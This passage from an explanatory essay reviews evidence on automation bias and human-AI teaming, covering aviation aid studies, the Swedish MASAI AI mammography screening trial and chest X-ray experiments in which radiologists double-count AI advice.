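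The student experiment allows a rough calculation of the reliability an aid needs. Each event on which the aid was right added 0.13 correct responses on average (11.2 over 88 events). Each event on which it failed cost 0.52 (6.2 over 12). If r is the share of events on which the aid is right, it breaks even when

r × 0.13 = (1 − r) × 0.52,

which gives r = 80%. One failure cancelled the benefit of about four correct prompts. The figure is approximate, partly because Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event as a catch, even if the student pressed the wrong button. The calculation also assumes that people would treat a worse aid in the same way. They would probably check it more, so each failure would cost less and the true threshold would be lower.

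In a 2007 synthesis of 20 studies, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated how reliable an imperfect diagnostic aid must be to improve human performance. They plotted performance against the aid's reliability, and the line crossed the unaided level at about 70%. Below that, people tended to do worse with the aid than without it. Reliability made more difference when the workload was high, which suggests that busy people depend more on an aid, whether or not it is reliable.

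The 70% figure is an average over different tasks and people, so it is a poor guide to any one decision, where the person's own accuracy also matters. Overall reliability can also be misleading when the event is rare. Suppose a fire breaks out on 1 flight in 10,000, and an alarm detects every fire but also sounds on 1 in 1,000 flights without one. The alarm is right on 99.9% of flights, far above 70%, but about 10 of the 11 alarms it sounds over 10,000 flights will be false. Making it less sensitive would reduce the false alarms but risk missing the real fire, so the pilot still has to check the other indicators at either setting.

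### More automation and worse recoveries

In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues ranked systems by their degree of automation, which rises when the machine takes on a later stage of a task or does more within a stage. A higher degree of automation went with better routine performance and, less clearly, a lower workload. It also went with worse performance after the automation failed and poorer awareness of the situation.

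The losses were most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. This fits the distinction between a prediction and an instruction, since an operator who only has to approve a choice can do so without working out what is happening. Onnasch and colleagues summarised the effects by statistical significance, so their analysis is better evidence of the direction of the effects than of their size.

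This trade-off may not show in an average over all cases. In Skitka's experiment, failures made up 12% of events and the aid still raised the total score. If failures are much rarer, the average will look better still, even if operators handle each one badly. Whether the automation is worth having then depends on how much harm a mishandled failure does, which can range from one lost point for a missed gauge reading in a student experiment to the loss of an aircraft in flight.

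Operators may recover poorly from a failure because they aren't paying attention when it happens, or because they notice it but don't know what to do. Inside Science reported in December 2014 on a simulator study in which Stephen Casner's team gave 16 pilots simple instrument failures, such as a faulty altimeter. The pilots were fairly good at noticing that something was wrong but poor at working out what. Casner's team attributed this to skills eroding without practice, as Bainbridge had predicted. Casner also said pilots are not really taught how to plan the investigation of a fault, so some of them may never have had the skill.

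### Difficult tasks with reliable and unreliable aids

If people rely more on an aid when a task is hard, the aid's reliability should matter more on hard tasks. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with 36 students each. The students had two seconds to decide whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. Some shapes were easy to classify, and others were close to the boundary between the two categories. On some trials, one of two cartoon figures suggested an answer. One figure was right 82% of the time and the other 50%, and the students learned the correct answer after every trial.

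Neither aid significantly changed accuracy on easy shapes. On difficult shapes, the 82% aid raised accuracy by about one percentage point over no aid in the first experiment, but this could be due to chance. In the second experiment, which randomly mixed trials with each aid and trials with none, the gain was clear, at 0.63 standard deviations. Wrong advice also did more harm on difficult shapes, where accuracy in the first experiment was 8 percentage points lower after wrong advice than after right advice. The difference on easy shapes was 4 points.

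These results support the older claim that difficulty increases both the value of good advice and the harm from bad advice. They give less support to the idea of a fixed threshold, because the 50% aid was far below 70% but did not significantly reduce accuracy in the second experiment. The students did respond more slowly with it than with no aid in both experiments. With only two possible answers, an aid that is right half the time is no better than guessing, and constant feedback gave the students a good chance of learning to ignore it.

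Zhang and colleagues may have underestimated automation bias. They excluded four participants from the first experiment for scoring below 50% on difficult shapes when the 82% reliable aid was wrong, which they took as a sign of not engaging with the task. But participants would also score poorly on these trials if they had automation bias and followed the aid because it was usually right.

Laboratory tasks with shapes still differ greatly from work in real cockpits. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 studies of people working with AI, some of them in aviation. It sorted the studies by field and topic without pooling effect sizes, so it does not provide a newer estimate of the reliability threshold.

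### Busy operators and rare failures

A large volume of information raises the machine's accuracy relative to the human's, because a computer can watch every gauge at once. It also makes it harder for the human to tell when the machine is wrong, because a busy operator has no time to check. The first effect makes augmentation (the human doing better with the aid than without it) more likely, and the second makes synergy (the two together doing better than either alone) less likely. In an experiment by Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey, which Zhang and colleagues cite, the aid offset some of the harm from time pressure, but people with the aid still did worse than the aid would have done alone.

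Busy operators sometimes rely on the computer less. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 paper by H. W. Sinaiko in which operators let the computer do most of the work when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. Their view of what the computer could do may have influenced them more than their workload did. None of these experiments isolates the effect of the volume of information. A heavy workload can come from many gauges, a joystick that needs constant attention or a short deadline. In Zhang's experiments, the difficult shapes contained no more information than the easy ones.

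The student and pilot experiments provide limited evidence about novelty because they tested failures of the aid in otherwise familiar situations. The gauges showed the information needed to respond correctly, and students without the aid almost always found it. With automation, people lost the habit of checking the gauges and, if Casner is right, practice in diagnosing faults. When a failure is one that no engineer foresaw, the instruments may not show what is wrong, and no procedure covers it. Bainbridge advised preparing operators for such failures by training them in general problem-solving strategies, since nobody can teach them the particular fault in advance. She saw an irony in training people to follow instructions and then relying on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover the problem.

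## Breast cancer screening and the volume of images

Breast cancer screening involves a large amount of information, but without most of the complications of a cockpit, where pilots usually also face time pressure and other duties, and sometimes a fault they have never seen. Radiologists look at mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), mostly from women without symptoms, and always answer the same question, which is whether the woman should come back for further tests. In Germany they read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Radiologists in southern Sweden find about 5 cancers in every 1,000 women they screen.

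Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), notes that readers miss a larger share of cancers as the disease becomes rarer. European programmes therefore use double reading, in which two radiologists read every examination. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. But double reading takes about twice the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

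The right answer usually becomes known later. If radiologists recall a woman, further tests and sometimes a biopsy show whether she has cancer. If they don't, doctors may still diagnose an interval cancer, which is one that screening did not detect and that is found before the next round (or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening). Some interval cancers were not visible at screening, but in about 20–30% of cases the earlier mammogram looks highly suspicious in hindsight.

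These later results make it possible to build and check an algorithm, because they provide the measurable outcome and the many similar cases that Kahneman and Klein required. The developers of Transpara, a commercial AI system, used more than 200,000 examinations to train and test it. These included earlier mammograms showing cancers that radiologists had missed, which should help the system avoid making the same errors as its users.

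### How the MASAI trial used AI

The Swedish trial known as MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with Transpara. Radiologists handled the second group's examinations as follows:

1. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. Examinations with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 went to two.
3. The radiologist read the images, already knowing the score.
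4. If the score was 8 or higher, the radiologist then switched on marks that the AI had placed around suspicious areas.
5. The radiologist cleared the woman, recalled her or referred the case to a meeting of two radiologists. The instructions for the riskiest 1% were to recall the woman unless the alarm was obviously false.

The second step allocates human attention rather than giving AI advice, because the score alone determined how many people read the images. The radiologist also saw the score and the marks, which are AI advice.

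The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group to read. One group is therefore unlikely to have had better readers.

### More cancers found with less reading

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the cancers found at screening and the workload. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) then reported the interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, published in *The Lancet* in January. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared.

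| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms.

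The trial mainly tested whether so much less reading would lead to more missed cancers. It was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Here the margin was 20% more interval cancers, or a ratio of 1.20 between the groups. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so the AI procedure passed.

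Passing the test does not prove that AI assistance prevents interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1, meaning no difference, and extends to 18% more interval cancers. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) nevertheless presents the 12% reduction as an effect of the AI. If the true rates were 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of showing the difference.

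The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant but can be interpreted in more than one way. The rates correspond to 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain part of this mismatch. If it does not, most of the extra cancers would not have come to light within two years had screening missed them.

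Finding such a cancer early can spare a woman harsher treatment later. But some of these cancers would never have harmed her, and finding those, which is called overdiagnosis, raises sensitivity just as much. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Another 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and carry more risk of overdiagnosis, though none of these extra in situ cancers had the lowest grade. The next screening round should help show whether the AI brought diagnoses forward, because if it did, radiologists should find fewer cancers among the same women.

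### What each party could do alone

MASAI compared radiologists using AI with pairs of radiologists, so to show augmentation they had to outperform two people, which is harder than outperforming one. The trial had no AI-only group, so it did not test synergy. According to *ESR Essentials*, recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, AI alone has outperformed radiologists on test sets but roughly matched them in ordinary screening.

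The scores from MASAI's first 80,000 women give a rough idea of what the AI would have done alone.

| Risk score | Examinations | Radiologists per examination | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

Recalling the 7.2% of women with an AI score of 10 would have caught 85% of the 244 cancers that the radiologists found. Recalling only the 1.2% whom the AI flagged as riskiest would have caught 56%. The radiologists recalled 2.2%, so at their recall rate the AI alone would have caught between 56% and 85% of these cancers. This comparison favours the radiologists because it leaves out any cancer that the AI ranked highly but they dismissed.

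The radiologists recalled only 416 of the 2,875 women with a score of 10, and half of those recalled had cancer. They also had information that the AI lacked. About a quarter of the recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9 were based on symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump.

### Directing attention and judging an image

AI can help a radiologist by showing where to look or by influencing what they conclude about something already in view. The trial combined both kinds of help.

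Most of the saved work comes from sorting the examinations. At the rate reported in the meta-analysis, second readers would find about 18 additional cancers in a group of 40,000 women. If the AI scores those cancers like the others, 85% of them are in examinations that still get two readers, and using one reader for the rest would miss about 3. But cancers that only a second reader notices may also be harder for the AI to detect. In earlier studies, the same version of the AI gave a score of 10 to only 45% of interval cancers. At that rate, about 10 of the 18 would be missed.

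But sorting alone can't explain why radiologists found more cancers than with standard double reading. Women with a score of 10 had two readers, as they would have without AI, and nearly everyone else had one instead of two. The extra detections must come mainly from a change in how the radiologists read, and the score and the marks could each have caused that change.

Lång and colleagues designed the procedure to use the bias that a score introduces. A radiologist who knows that 1 in 14 examinations on a list contains a cancer should be more willing to recall a patient than one who expects 1 in 5,000. This is automation bias only if the radiologist gives the score more weight than it deserves. The marks could draw the radiologist's attention to a small shadow they had overlooked in an image. Each mark also had a suspicion score, which could change the radiologist's mind about a shadow they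 had thought harmless.

Two earlier studies, one Swedish and one Hungarian, found only 4–5% more cancers when AI supplemented a single radiologist than with double reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish study, in which radiologists read without seeing the AI's result and a high score only sent the examination to a consensus meeting. MASAI's much larger gain suggests that seeing the advice while reading helps, but the studies also used different software.

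Lång told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* (2026), that her team is running the AI on the control group's images. This could show whether radiologists without AI missed more cancers in examinations that the AI would have scored high. Separating the effect of the score from that of the marks would still require a trial in which radiologists see only the score in one group and only the marks in another.

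Practice may have contributed as well. The AI group found 20% more cancers than the control group among the first 80,000 women, and 29% more in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to use the AI and came to trust it as they saw the results of recalls. That would fit the pooled evidence on feedback, but the rise is small enough that it could be chance.

### Wrong suggestions

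In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how wrong advice affects radiologists. They asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, with suggestions from a supposed AI. The suggestions were correct for all 10 training images and wrong for 12 of the 40 test images. The last column combines the results for all 40 test images.

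| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The supposed AI's suggestions were right on 70% of the test images, and only the most experienced group did about as well. Experience made radiologists somewhat less likely to be misled by wrong suggestions, but it made almost no difference when the suggestions were right. Each of the three groups rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions.

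The experiment's artificial setup probably encouraged errors, because the researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong and made the supposed AI look perfect during training. The radiologists never read images without suggestions, so the drop in accuracy may partly reflect harder images. They also had to choose a category instead of deciding whether to recall a woman, and a wrong category does not always lead to a wrong recall decision.

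The form of the advice differed too. The supposed AI proposed an answer that a radiologist could simply accept. MASAI's AI gave a risk score, and most examinations with a score of 10 contain no cancer, so its users still had to judge for themselves. The cockpit studies found a similar difference between predictions and instructions.

A 2026 study addressed some of these weaknesses by using a real AI. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had 10 readers go through 60 cases without AI, and again six weeks later with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026). Taib, Partridge and colleagues report in *Automation bias in action*, an abstract of the same study, that the readers had a median of 14 years in the job.

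On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% with the AI. Eye tracking also showed that they examined these images slightly less closely. But on the 14 healthy cases where the AI raised a false alarm, the readers made fewer false alarms with it than without it. The AI's misses therefore did more damage than its false alarms, which resembles the pattern of omission errors in Skitka's experiment.

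Both changes also mean that readers recalled fewer women in the second round, so some of the drop in sensitivity may come from a general reluctance to recall. Of the 60 cases, 40 had cancer, and the AI missed 14 of those 40. These proportions don't resemble screening, so the study shows how much harm a miss can do but not how often misses happen in practice.

Such harm probably occurred in MASAI too. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes a separate eye-tracking study in which radiologists with AI looked longer at the flagged areas and less at the rest of the breast. That helps them find cancers in the flagged areas but makes cancers elsewhere easier to miss. Interval cancers did not clearly rise in MASAI, so any cancers missed this way were probably offset by others that the AI helped radiologists find.

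### Other programmes

Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain that MASAI may not generalise. The trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and radiologists of moderate to high experience. Follow-up lasted only two years. Experience matters particularly because only one radiologist read the mammograms of most women in the AI group, and the least experienced readers in Dratsch's study were the most likely to follow a suggestion that made an image look worse than it was.

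According to Allegretto, no other randomised trial of AI in mammography screening had reported results as of January 2026. Other support comes from non-randomised studies. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives figures for two national programmes. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, at nearly the same recall rate. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, while false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63% and reading workload fell by a third.

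These studies make it less likely that the gain depends on something particular to the Swedish programme. For example, German radiologists recalled almost twice the share of women that Swedish radiologists did, and still found more cancers with AI. But the women or the radiologists in the groups may have differed in other ways, and finding more cancers does not rule out overdiagnosis.

### When a large volume helps

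The large volume of images in MASAI was useful because it consisted of many separate cases, few of which needed much attention. The AI ranked them well enough that 92% of them needed only one radiologist. If the AI had ranked the important cases low, the same procedure would have moved radiologists' attention away from them.

A high volume of images therefore predicts that AI will save work when it can identify a large group of cases in which a second look would rarely change the outcome. It also predicts better decisions if, in the remaining cases, the AI points out things that people miss, and people reject most of its false alarms while staying careful when it raises none. The pooled evidence on division of labour is consistent with this.

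The question in screening also stays the same, there are thousands of past cases with known answers, and radiologists see the results of their recalls. MASAI can't separate the effect of volume from that of these advantages. It also doesn't show that AI helps with a single decision that involves a long file. An AI can rank 50,000 mammograms by risk because each is a complete case, but one page of a file may matter only because of what is on another page.

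## Chest X-rays and the patient history the AI lacks

Radiologists in the Swedish screening trial sometimes recalled a woman because she had reported a lump, information the AI did not have. The trial did not vary who had such information, so it cannot show how much the information helped. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured this for chest X-rays by giving or withholding the patient's history and, separately, AI advice. They first released the working paper in 2023, and the latest version is from August 2026.

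A chest X-ray alone often can't settle the diagnosis. A white patch on the lung can be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is the usual cause, but if the patient has no cough, cancer becomes more likely. The AI in the experiment, a Stanford model called CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and uses only the image, not the patient's history. Histories are harder to train on, partly because US privacy rules require someone to check the written notes by hand before researchers can use them.

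### Four versions of a case

In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists assessed cases drawn from the records of 324 past Stanford patients. Every case included the X-ray, either alone or with the patient's history, the AI's output, or both. The history consisted of the referring doctor's note, vital signs and laboratory results. Some notes described symptoms and suspected diseases, while others contained only the word "Trauma". The AI's output was a list of conditions with a probability for each.

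The radiologists used a slider to give their own probability for each condition, then decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results concern two broad findings: airspace opacity, in which something other than air fills part of the lung, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order the existing tests mostly for patients they already suspect are ill. The researchers therefore asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai to read all 324 X-rays along with the patient histories. A condition counted as present if the average of the five specialists' probabilities was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with the result of that averaging.

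The researchers ran the comparison in three ways, because each has a weakness that another avoids.

| Variant | Radiologists | Procedure | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 patients, 15 in each of the four versions | Nobody reads the same patient with and without AI |
| 2 | 33 | 60 patients, each read in all four versions, at least two weeks apart | Readers may remember a patient |
| 3 | 35 | 50 patients, each read first without AI and then with it | A second look may help by itself |

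Radiologists' memory of earlier sessions does not seem to have affected the results in the second variant. Seeing the AI's advice moved a radiologist's answer towards the AI's in that session, but had no effect when the radiologist read the same patient's X-ray in a later session.

### The history helped and the advice did not

For each condition, the error is the distance between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict, which is either 0% or 100%. Someone who gives 30% to a condition that is absent is off by 30 points. Combining the three variants gives these average errors:

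| | Without AI advice | With AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 22.6 points | 22.9 points |
| X-ray and history | 21.7 points | 22.1 points |

Without AI advice, the patient history reduced the error by 0.9 points, or 4%, a small but statistically significant gain. The effect of AI advice was too small to distinguish from zero, so there was no augmentation on average.

The quality of the AI does not explain this. For a randomly chosen pair of patients, one with a condition and one without it, the AI gave the first a higher probability of having the condition 85% of the time. By this measure it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined the radiologists' unaided answers with the AI's would have reached 88%, so each set of answers added information to the other.

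The advice moved the radiologists' answers closer to the AI's, reducing the average distance between them from 21 points to 17. There is no sign that the radiologists were careless. They were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally diagnosed these patients, and offering some of the study's radiologists a $120 bonus for accuracy made no difference. They took about 4% longer with the advice than without it.

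### When the advice helped and when it did harm

The average effect combines gains and losses that roughly cancel out. The AI's advice made the radiologists more accurate when it gave a condition a probability below 20%, but less accurate when it gave a probability between about 20% and 60%. Too few cases had very high probabilities to say much about them.

The radiologists' own confidence had the opposite effect. Advice helped those who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that a condition was absent. This pattern is less certain, because the researchers used the same unaided answers both to group the cases and to measure the change. A radiologist who is confident and right partly by luck will tend to do worse on any second reading, with or without AI. Grouping by the AI's probability avoids this problem because the AI gives the same answer every time.

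A person who used the advice perfectly would never do worse on average in any of these groups, since they could always ignore it. Agarwal and colleagues infer that the radiologists made two errors. The first, which they call automation neglect, is relying too little on the AI. The second, which they call signal dependence neglect, is treating the AI's opinion as separate evidence when the AI had looked at the same X-ray.

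### Counting the same X-ray twice

The second error is easiest to see in odds. Suppose the odds of a disease are even before anyone looks at the X-ray. A radiologist reads it and concludes that the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the disease, a probability of 80%. An AI that has read the same X-ray also gives 4 to 1.

Because the AI relied on the same white patch as the radiologist, its agreement is some reassurance that the radiologist did not misread the X-ray, but it adds little evidence about the patient. The odds should therefore stay close to 4 to 1. Multiplying the two odds, which gives 16 to 1, or 94%, would be right if the AI had relied on separate evidence, such as a blood test. If the treatment is risky enough that a doctor should start it only at odds above 10 to 1, a radiologist who multiplies the odds will wrongly recommend it.

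Multiplying the strength of the doctor's evidence by that of the AI's is very useful when the two are independent. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) give the example of a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 people. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has examined the patient, a flag means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the patient on independent evidence, the chance is 83%.

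To test for the two errors, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation to the answers of radiologists who had read the same patients with and without AI:

log(odds with AI) = b × log(AI's evidence) + d × log(odds without AI).

"AI's evidence" is the factor by which the AI's output should change the odds. For a perfect user, b and d are both 1, and the factor accounts for what the radiologist has already seen. The best-fitting version of the equation omitted this adjustment and gave estimates of b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. The radiologists behaved as if the AI's evidence were independent of their own, but gave it only about a quarter of the weight that independent evidence should get.

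The two errors partly offset each other. With these weights, the radiologist in the example would end up at about 5 to 1 instead of 16 to 1, and would not cross the threshold. But underweighting the AI does not help when double counting moves the answer in the wrong direction. Suppose that 15% of patients have a condition, and that the AI's probabilities are accurate and already reflect everything on the X-ray. A radiologist puts a patient's chance of having the condition at 30%, and the AI puts it at 25%. The radiologist should come down to 25%. But because 25% is above the usual 15%, a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, with the estimated weights, goes up to 36%.

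That difference can change a decision. Judging by their recommendations, the typical radiologist considered a false alarm half as bad as a missed diagnosis, which makes follow-up worthwhile above a probability of about 33%. In this example, using the AI leads the radiologist to recommend unnecessary follow-up for a patient they would otherwise have correctly left alone.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 23% of readings, treating the AI's prediction as independent of the radiologist's own information would shift the assessment in the wrong direction. AI advice increased the error in those readings by 4.2 points. In another 52%, the shift would be in the right direction but too large, and advice increased the error by 3.2 points. In the remaining 25%, the shift would be in the right direction without overshooting, and advice reduced the error by 9.5 points. Weighted by how often they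 occur, these changes nearly cancel. Chance variation in the unaided readings may exaggerate the differences here too, because the grouping depends on those readings.

Another possibility, which the researchers leave open, is that the radiologists reasoned well but misunderstood what the AI's numbers meant. In the first variant, the AI's probabilities averaged about 31%, although the specialists judged the two main conditions present in only about 15% of cases. The 85% score does not reflect this overestimate, because it depends only on how the AI ranks patients. A radiologist who accepted an inflated 40% as correct would become less accurate even without double counting. Rescaling the AI's numbers before showing them would fix that problem, but not double counting.

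### How informative advice can make a decision worse

Agarwal and colleagues prove that if people weigh their own evidence correctly, giving advice too little weight cannot alone make their decisions worse. They move in the right direction but not far enough, so if they change a decision, someone who used the advice perfectly would have changed it too. Giving advice too much weight can make decisions worse, as can treating it as independent of their own evidence.

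In Amin and colleagues' more general account, the benefit of advice, for common measures of error, equals the value of the new information in it minus the loss from using it badly. Advice does harm when the loss is larger than the value. An accurate AI can therefore be a poor adviser if the person it advises already knows most of what it reports.

In their main example, a person estimates some quantity, and both the person and the AI have a collection of clues. The person treats the two collections as separate even though some clues are in both. The advice then reduces the average squared error if and only if

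τ_A > (τ_0 + τ_H)(2λ − 1).

Here λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The terms τ_A, τ_H and τ_0 are the precisions of the AI's evidence, the person's evidence and what was known beforehand, and a higher precision means less uncertainty. If λ is below one half, the right-hand side is negative, so any AI helps, however weak. If λ is above one half, the AI helps only if it is strong enough.

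The following table applies their formulas to a fairly weak AI, with τ_0 = τ_H = 1 and τ_A = 0.5. The numbers are average squared errors, so lower is better.

| AI's clues that the person already has | Person alone | AI alone | Together, perfect use | Together, treated as separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.443 | 0.448 |
| 80% | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.493 | 0.528 |

In the second row the advice contains new information worth 0.007, but double counting costs 0.035, so the person would do better without it.

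This overlap in evidence is different from error overlap but tends to cause it, because a misleading shadow on an X-ray can lead both the radiologist and the AI to the same error. Nobody has measured λ for chest X-rays, and the model assumes that people give the AI full weight, which these radiologists did not. But the model explains why contextual information matters. A patient history that only the radiologist has is useful, but it doesn't increase the amount of new information that the AI's reading gives a radiologist who has read the same X-ray.

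### Which cases should go to whom

If advice harms some decisions, a hospital might do better by choosing who handles each case. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best policy for airspace opacity, using the AI's predicted probability to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with AI advice. They assumed that a radiologist costs $10 per case and the AI costs nothing.

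The best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI depends on how much a missed diagnosis costs. Below about $100, the AI should decide nearly every case. If the cost is high enough, the AI should decide 49% of cases alone and radiologists should handle the other 51%, most of them without seeing the AI's output. At most about a quarter of all cases would then go to a radiologist with AI advice. The most accurate version of this policy makes fewer costly errors than sending every case to a radiologist, and saves $4.90 per case.

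The earlier results explain this pattern. When the AI is confident that a condition is absent, its advice helps radiologists, but the AI alone does even better than a radiologist with the advice. When the AI is unsure, radiologists are more accurate than the AI, but its advice makes them worse. If radiologists combined the AI's advice with their own information perfectly, the best policy at $10,000 per missed diagnosis would instead be to let the AI decide 21% of cases alone, to save money, and show radiologists its advice in the rest.

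These savings would be hard to achieve in a hospital. The calculation treats one condition at a time, whereas a radiologist looks for many in the same X-ray. If the AI is confident about the lungs but not about the heart, a radiologist still has to read the image. Radiologists may also read images differently if they know they receive only the cases on which the AI is not confident.

### Experience did not predict who benefited

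The average effect was close to zero, but some radiologists became more accurate with AI and others less. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024), Yu, Moehring and colleagues tried to predict which radiologists would benefit. They studied 15 chest findings, using the 140 radiologists from the first two variants for whom they had data.

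The radiologists' experience ranged from 1 to 45 years, according to Rajpurkar's *Reporting Summary* (2024) for the same study, and 73 of the 136 who answered a survey had used AI tools before. Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI did not reliably predict the benefit of AI assistance, either separately or together.

The half of the radiologists who gained the most improved by 0.47 points on average, and the other half got worse by 0.36. Dividing the radiologists instead by the gain that the three characteristics predicted produced two groups that improved by 0.07 and 0.09 points. Each of those figures has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so experience could still make a moderate difference.

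Less accurate radiologists did not consistently gain more either, although a simple analysis suggests that they did. A radiologist who was unlucky on the unaided cases looks unskilled and will probably improve on the next reading even if the AI doesn't help. When Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring skill on one set of patients and improvement on another, the strong relationship between low skill and large gains disappeared.

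The AI's own errors better predicted whether assistance helped. Inaccurate AI predictions made radiologists less accurate across all findings combined and on about half of the individual ones. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a 2026 analysis by Daniel Martin, in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more from the AI. That fits the earlier example of 100 cases, where success depends on knowing whether the person or the AI is wrong.

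In Dratsch's mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong AI suggestions. That is compatible with the finding of Yu and colleagues, who measured the net effect of right and wrong advice.

### How much depends on the specialists' standard

The five specialists had read the patient histories. Radiologists who also read them may have agreed with the specialists more often partly because they had seen the same notes, even where the notes were misleading. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis with other standards. The table shows the change in average error, in points, from adding the history or the AI advice to the X-ray alone. A negative number is an improvement.

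| Standard | Effect of history | Effect of AI advice | Radiologists less accurate than the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five specialists | −0.9 | +0.3 | 78% |
| Five specialists, only the clear cases | −0.4 | +0.7 | 61% |
| Other participants, with the history | −1.4 | +0.8 | 43% |
| Other participants, without the history | +0.3 | +1.9 | 48% |

The gain from the history is no longer statistically significant in the clear cases, and it disappears when the standard comes from people who never saw the history. The disappearance is unsurprising, because such a standard leaves out what the history adds to a diagnosis. But it shows that the experiment cannot fully separate better diagnosis from closer agreement with the people who set the standard. The AI's superiority is also less certain than the 78% suggests. The lack of an average benefit from AI advice is a more robust finding, although the advice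 gave a small improvement of 0.6 points when the standard was the specialists' average probability, not rounded to yes or no.

The AI dates from 2019, which is old by current standards, and it reduces each X-ray to 320 by 320 pixels. A better image model would make fewer errors, but its only input would still be the X-ray, which the radiologist also has. A model that also used the patient history would reduce the radiologist's advantage.

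Practice with feedback may matter more. The radiologists saw 50 example X-rays with the AI's output before they began, but the instructions contain no mention of feedback on whether their answers were right. The radiologists in the Swedish trial did see the results of their recalls.

### Context and the value of advice

The AI advice changed the radiologists' error by about the same amount whether or not they had the patient history. If dependence on context made the advice more valuable, it should have helped more with the history, but its estimated effect was 0.1 points worse. The margin of error on that difference is about 1 point either way, as large as the effect of the history itself, so the experiment can't rule out a difference that would matter.

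When a decision depends on facts the AI lacks, a person who has them should therefore take part, if those facts are reliable. Laboratory results probably are, but a judge's impression of a defendant may not be. The AI's lack of context does not predict that the person will decide better with its advice. For that, the person also needs to know how much the advice adds to what they already know. The researchers told the radiologists that the AI used only the X-ray, but that was not enough.

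A hospital could have radiologists report a probability based on the X-ray and the history, without seeing the AI's. A formula fitted to past cases, rather than the radiologist, would then combine the two probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the 88% benchmark this way. They did not test whether radiologists would still report their true estimates if they knew that a formula would adjust them.

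## Bail hearings and disputed values

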